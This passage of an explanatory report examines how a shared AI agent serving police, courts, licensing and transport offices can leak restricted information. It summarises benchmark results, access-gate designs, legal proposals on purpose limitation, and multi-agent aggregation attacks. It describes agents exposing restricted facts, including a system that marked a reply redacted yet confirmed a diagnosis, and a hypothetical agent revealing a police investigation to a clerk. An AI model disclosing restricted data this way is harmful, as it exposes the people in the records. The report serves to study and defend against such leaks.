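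When agents could read and write shared notes as well as private ones, they found 14 to 25 percentage points more of the facts they needed. But the share of restricted facts exposed to the wrong user also rose, from 15–28%, depending on the privacy instructions, to 36–50%. Agents asked each other fewer questions, and the leaks shifted from their messages to the shared notes.

*GateMem* (2026) tested shared memory with 2,218 questions about long invented histories from settings such as hospitals and offices. Given the whole history, GPT-5.4 properly answered 91.4% of legitimate medical questions and mishandled 10.4% of those it should have refused or answered only in part. In the office histories, it mishandled 33.9% of such questions. A search that took the asker's role and the access rules into account cut that to 19.9%, but it also lowered the share of legitimate questions answered properly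 from 89.6% to 76.0%. On the medical questions, the same search lowered that share to 37.1% and left the mishandled share at about 11%.

Partial refusals can also reveal private information. In one *GateMem* example, a relative asks whether a chart is for dermatology or for a sexually transmitted infection. One system labelled its reply as redacted, then confirmed that the chart was for the infection.

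Two other results are more encouraging. *HEAMS* (2026) added a rule to a memory system to recall only what a task needs. The share of forbidden facts it leaked fell from 35.3% to 16.7%, while the share of helpful answers fell only from 74.9% to 70.1%. In *It Takes Two* (2026), special training reduced the share of protected details a small model had leaked by the end of 48 tasks from about 26% to less than 5%.

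Better models may therefore help, but agents that pass on more of the useful information still tend to leak more. *CI-Work* (2026) found this pattern in a test of business agents, whose violation rates ranged from 15.8% to 50.9%.

### Putting the rules outside the model

In Thornton and colleagues' design, a gate made of ordinary software, rather than the model, controls access to documents. The gate checks the asker's role, the people or cases assigned to the asker, and a label on the document listing who may receive it. It withholds the document from the model unless every check passes. Because the gate doesn't read the question, no wording can get around it, and the model can't leak a document it hasn't received.

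The researchers tested the gate on all 2,520 pairings of 24 invented people at a clinic with 105 documents. It made the right decision each time, which shows only that they had built it correctly. They then had language models write the labels. The models correctly identified how sensitive a document was 78% to 86% of the time, but some reproduced the list of permitted readers for as few as 23% of documents. The gate refused 100 of the 259 requests it should have allowed when it used GPT-5.4's labels, and released 64 documents it should have withheld when it used Claude Sonnet 5's.

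When the models labelled the same documents again with an identical request, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 decisions changed. One person had written the correct labels, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable disagreements, but that can't explain why a model's own decisions changed. Thornton and colleagues conclude that a document's contents don't determine who should read it, and that an accountable person has to decide.

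In their design, a role counts only in the setting that grants it, so a doctor acting as an administrator can't open patients' charts. That rule addresses what went wrong in Zhengzhou, where one official held both a health post and a public order post. But it would work only if his subordinates couldn't edit the list of roles.

The gate releases or withholds whole documents, so releasing a report that contains an address and a diagnosis reveals both. It also doesn't control what the model writes after receiving a document, or what the model carries over from earlier in a conversation.

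### Searching with the requester's own rights

An agent shouldn't have its own login. When a clerk uses it, it should be able to open only what the clerk could open. This prevents the master-login problem but does nothing about people who already have too much access or who misuse what they have.

Like the German police platforms, an agent makes broad access more dangerous, because slow manual work no longer limits what people can learn. Agencies that give staff an agent should therefore reconsider access rights that were harmless only because nobody could use them fully.

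### Separate memories and separate models

The city could give each agency its own memory, but then a note from a joint meeting would have no obvious home. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes tagging each note with the people who were present when the agent recorded it. The agent may use the note later only if everyone now in the conversation was in that original group. If A is the group tagged on the note and V is the group now present, the condition is:

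V ⊆ A

Suppose a detective and a licensing clerk discuss a bar with the agent. The agent can use its note of that conversation when either of them returns alone, but not when a traffic planner joins them. If the software can't tell who is present, the agent uses only public notes. In 79 invented scenarios, no forbidden note reached the model. Liu explains that this result follows from the design, since the rule is a simple membership test, and that the evidence is preliminary.

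The rule controls who receives a fact but not what they use it for. The clerk heard the detective's suspicion legitimately, so nothing prevents the agent from recalling it when the clerk decides on the bar's permit a month later. The Dutch partnerships have the same problem with what people remember from meetings, but software could also tag notes with a purpose, which is hard to do with human memory.

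Giving each agency its own fine-tuned copy of a model, with further training on only that agency's data, keeps one agency's memorised records out of another's copy. But every copy inherits the original model's faults, and fine-tuning can create new ones. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that harmless training can damage a model's ability to judge what is private. After training to be more helpful, a model might mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application. An agency would have to repeat its privacy tests after every round of training, even if the new data contained nothing sensitive.

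### Purpose limitation for trained models

Separate versions also raise the question of whether one agency may hand its model to another. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, imagine a hospital that trains a model to detect depression using voice recordings patients volunteered for research. An insurer acquires the model and runs it on callers to its hotline. The GDPR doesn't restrict the handover if the model's weights are anonymous data. It does cover using the model on a named caller, but people who need insurance can hardly refuse consent.

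A philosopher and a legal scholar propose two rules. Developers could train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which they collected its training data. Anyone who trains a model on an existing dataset would have to prove what the data were originally for and keep to that purpose. They also want developers of models with dangerous secondary uses to register them with a supervisory authority. They argue that the EU's AI Act leaves a gap because it doesn't treat reuse of a model as a risk in itself.

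In the imagined city, the police might train a model on arrest reports to predict which bars will have fights, and the licensing office might ask for a copy. The office would receive no arrest reports, but its decisions would depend on thousands of them. The proposal would block the transfer unless the police had also collected the reports for licensing. The gap in the law is narrower for public bodies than for insurers, because an agency usually can't rely on consent and needs a legal power to run a named applicant through the model. But a power to assess applicants may well be broad enough to cover the bar model.

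Hardly any use of a general language model would satisfy the strict version of the rule, because developers train these models on text that people wrote for many different purposes. A city could still apply the rule to the records it adds itself. The second rule on Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's project page requires only that the purposes be "compatible", which is more practical, but American judges disagreed over that word in the SAVE case. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier expect their rule to help research, because patients could give their data without worrying about where the model ends up. That seems right, and residents might be more open with a benefits office for the same reason.

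### Stated purposes and logs

The agent can also ask for a purpose with each request. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that turns each request into a short-lived certificate, which narrows what the agent may do. If a clerk with the right to suspend licences asked the agent to look up an address, the agent would be unable to suspend anything. The certificate doesn't prove that later uses of the data fit the purpose, because the clerk can use the address for anything once she has seen it.

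An audit log helps catch such misuse later, if it is more detailed than the one Hesse's police keep. Liu's design records the exact text that entered the model, the source of each item and the reason for admitting it. A driver who challenged a decision could then find out whether the clerk's agent had used a police note. But this log would hold a copy of everybody's sensitive data in one place, so the city would need to restrict access to it and set a deletion date.

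### One plate reading, four answers

At 11:40 on a Tuesday night, the camera at Station Road reads a taxi's plate, ten minutes after somebody robbed a shop nearby. All four agencies ask the agent questions that involve this reading.

| Agency | Purpose | Answer | Conditions | Log entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport department | Time the lights for late evenings | 412 vehicles passed between 11 pm and midnight | Totals only, no plates | Planner; signal timing; one total released |
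| Police | Find vehicles leaving the robbery | The taxi's plate, photo, time and direction | Detective assigned to the case; 20-minute window | Detective; case number; 31 plates released |
| Criminal court | Test the reading as evidence | The original photo, the software's reading and any correction | Judge's order; both sides receive the file | Judge; order number; file released to both sides |
| Licensing office | Check that working taxis are insured | This taxi's insurance ran out on Sunday | No time, place or mention of the robbery | Clerk; insurance check; one result released |

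The model shouldn't receive the full plate reading and then filter it for each agency. For the licensing office, ordinary software can compare the plate with the insurance list and give the model only the result. The model then has no location to reveal when it writes to the clerk.

Two months later, the taxi driver pays for new insurance and applies to renew his licence. The clerk asks the agent whether there is any reason to delay. Using only the clerk's access rights, the agent finds in the licence file that he is the taxi's only driver. It reads in the city's published rules that the cameras' records are deleted after 30 days unless the police save them as evidence. It then checks whether any readings of the taxi remain, which clerks may do because drivers are entitled to ask what data the city holds. It finds one that is 60 days old, with its details restricted. The agent tells the clerk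 that the taxi appears to be part of a police investigation, and she puts the application aside.

Every search was allowed and had a proper purpose, and the log contains three routine entries. From the combined results, the clerk learned something that the police had never released and that she had no right to know. That conclusion may also be misleading, since the driver could be the witness who called the police. The clerk had no bad intentions and may not know how the agent reached it.

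Liu's design would close this gap, because its direct lookup gives the same "not found" reply whether a record is missing or off limits, but gaps from other combinations would remain. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) argues mathematically that limiting what each agent reveals does not equally limit what a chain of agents reveals.

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested defences against such combinations. They split facts among several agents, so that one knew customers' names, another their purchases and a third their insurance claims. A questioner who combined the answers could learn that a man with no diagnosed heart condition was secretly monitoring his heart. The tests covered 119 scenarios, some harmful and some harmless. With two of the three models, agents that only reasoned before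 answering blocked 31% to 39% of the harmful questions. Agents that also considered what the questioner might be trying to learn blocked 89% to 97%, but the harmless tasks succeeded only 53% to 62% of the time, down from 64% to 76%.

The defence with the best balance let the agents share a record of all the questions and let any one of them veto an answer. They blocked 86% to 90% of harmful questions, and harmless tasks succeeded 66% to 70% of the time. This defence would be a problem for the city because the licensing office's agent would need to know what detectives had been asking about. An independent office could hold the record instead. The defence may also work less well on the clerk, because her question was innocent, while the attackers in the experiment had a plan for extracting the secret.

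### When instructions conflict

The four agencies would also give the agent conflicting instructions. The police tell it never to reveal an investigation. The licensing office has to tell applicants the reasons for a delay. The transport department wants readings deleted within the hour, but a court may order the city to give them to a defence lawyer. If the city puts all of this into the agent's instructions, the model will still answer each time, even though nobody has decided which agency should prevail. The answer may also vary from day to day, as the document labels did.

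*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, says that who can settle such conflicts depends on who has authority over the agents. It distinguishes three situations. One organisation may govern every agent and be able to change any of them. Several organisations may share a system under agreed rules, with none controlling the whole. On the open internet, there may be no central authority.

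The imagined city looks like the first situation because it has one mayor and probably one contract. Legally it is closer to the second, since a mayor can't tell a judge what evidence to admit. If the city treats its situation as the first, the contract manager, perhaps someone in the IT department, will end up settling conflicts between the police and the courts while editing the agent's instructions.

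A better starting rule would let the agent release a record only if the agency that collected it decides that its own law allows the release and the agency that wants it has a legal power to use it. But withholding a record can also do harm. A defendant might go to prison because the agent withheld the reading that put his car across town. Where one law demands disclosure and another demands secrecy, the agent should stop and pass the request to a named official in each agency, and a judge should decide if they disagree. Federal judges split in the SAVE case, which is a good reason not to leave such questions to software.

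Public bodies aren't well prepared for this work. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six officials at six German agencies. Separate data protection and security units could veto projects, but they got involved mainly when something changed, such as when a project launched or started using a new kind of data. Continuous oversight after approval was rare. Some staff cut back their plans before showing them to these units. The sample is tiny, and the officials had all taken a course coordinated by one of the researchers, but the pattern resembles San Diego's annual reviews.

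An agent can take on a new use whenever someone types a new kind of question. This function creep can happen without a purchase, a policy change or anything else that would prompt a review. Schmitz and colleagues therefore want the staff who use agents to do more of the daily oversight, with some central control and better coordination between departments. One official who already worked in a cross-department group described it as "unlocking the potential" of many projects.

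Such a group could start by reviewing the gate's refusals, because each one records an agency's request that the rules don't allow. If the licensing office got the same refusal 40 times in a month, the group could ask whether the rule was too strict or the clerks were asking for things they shouldn't have. It should also read a random sample of the agent's answers, since the clerk's question about the taxi driver would never have appeared among the refusals.
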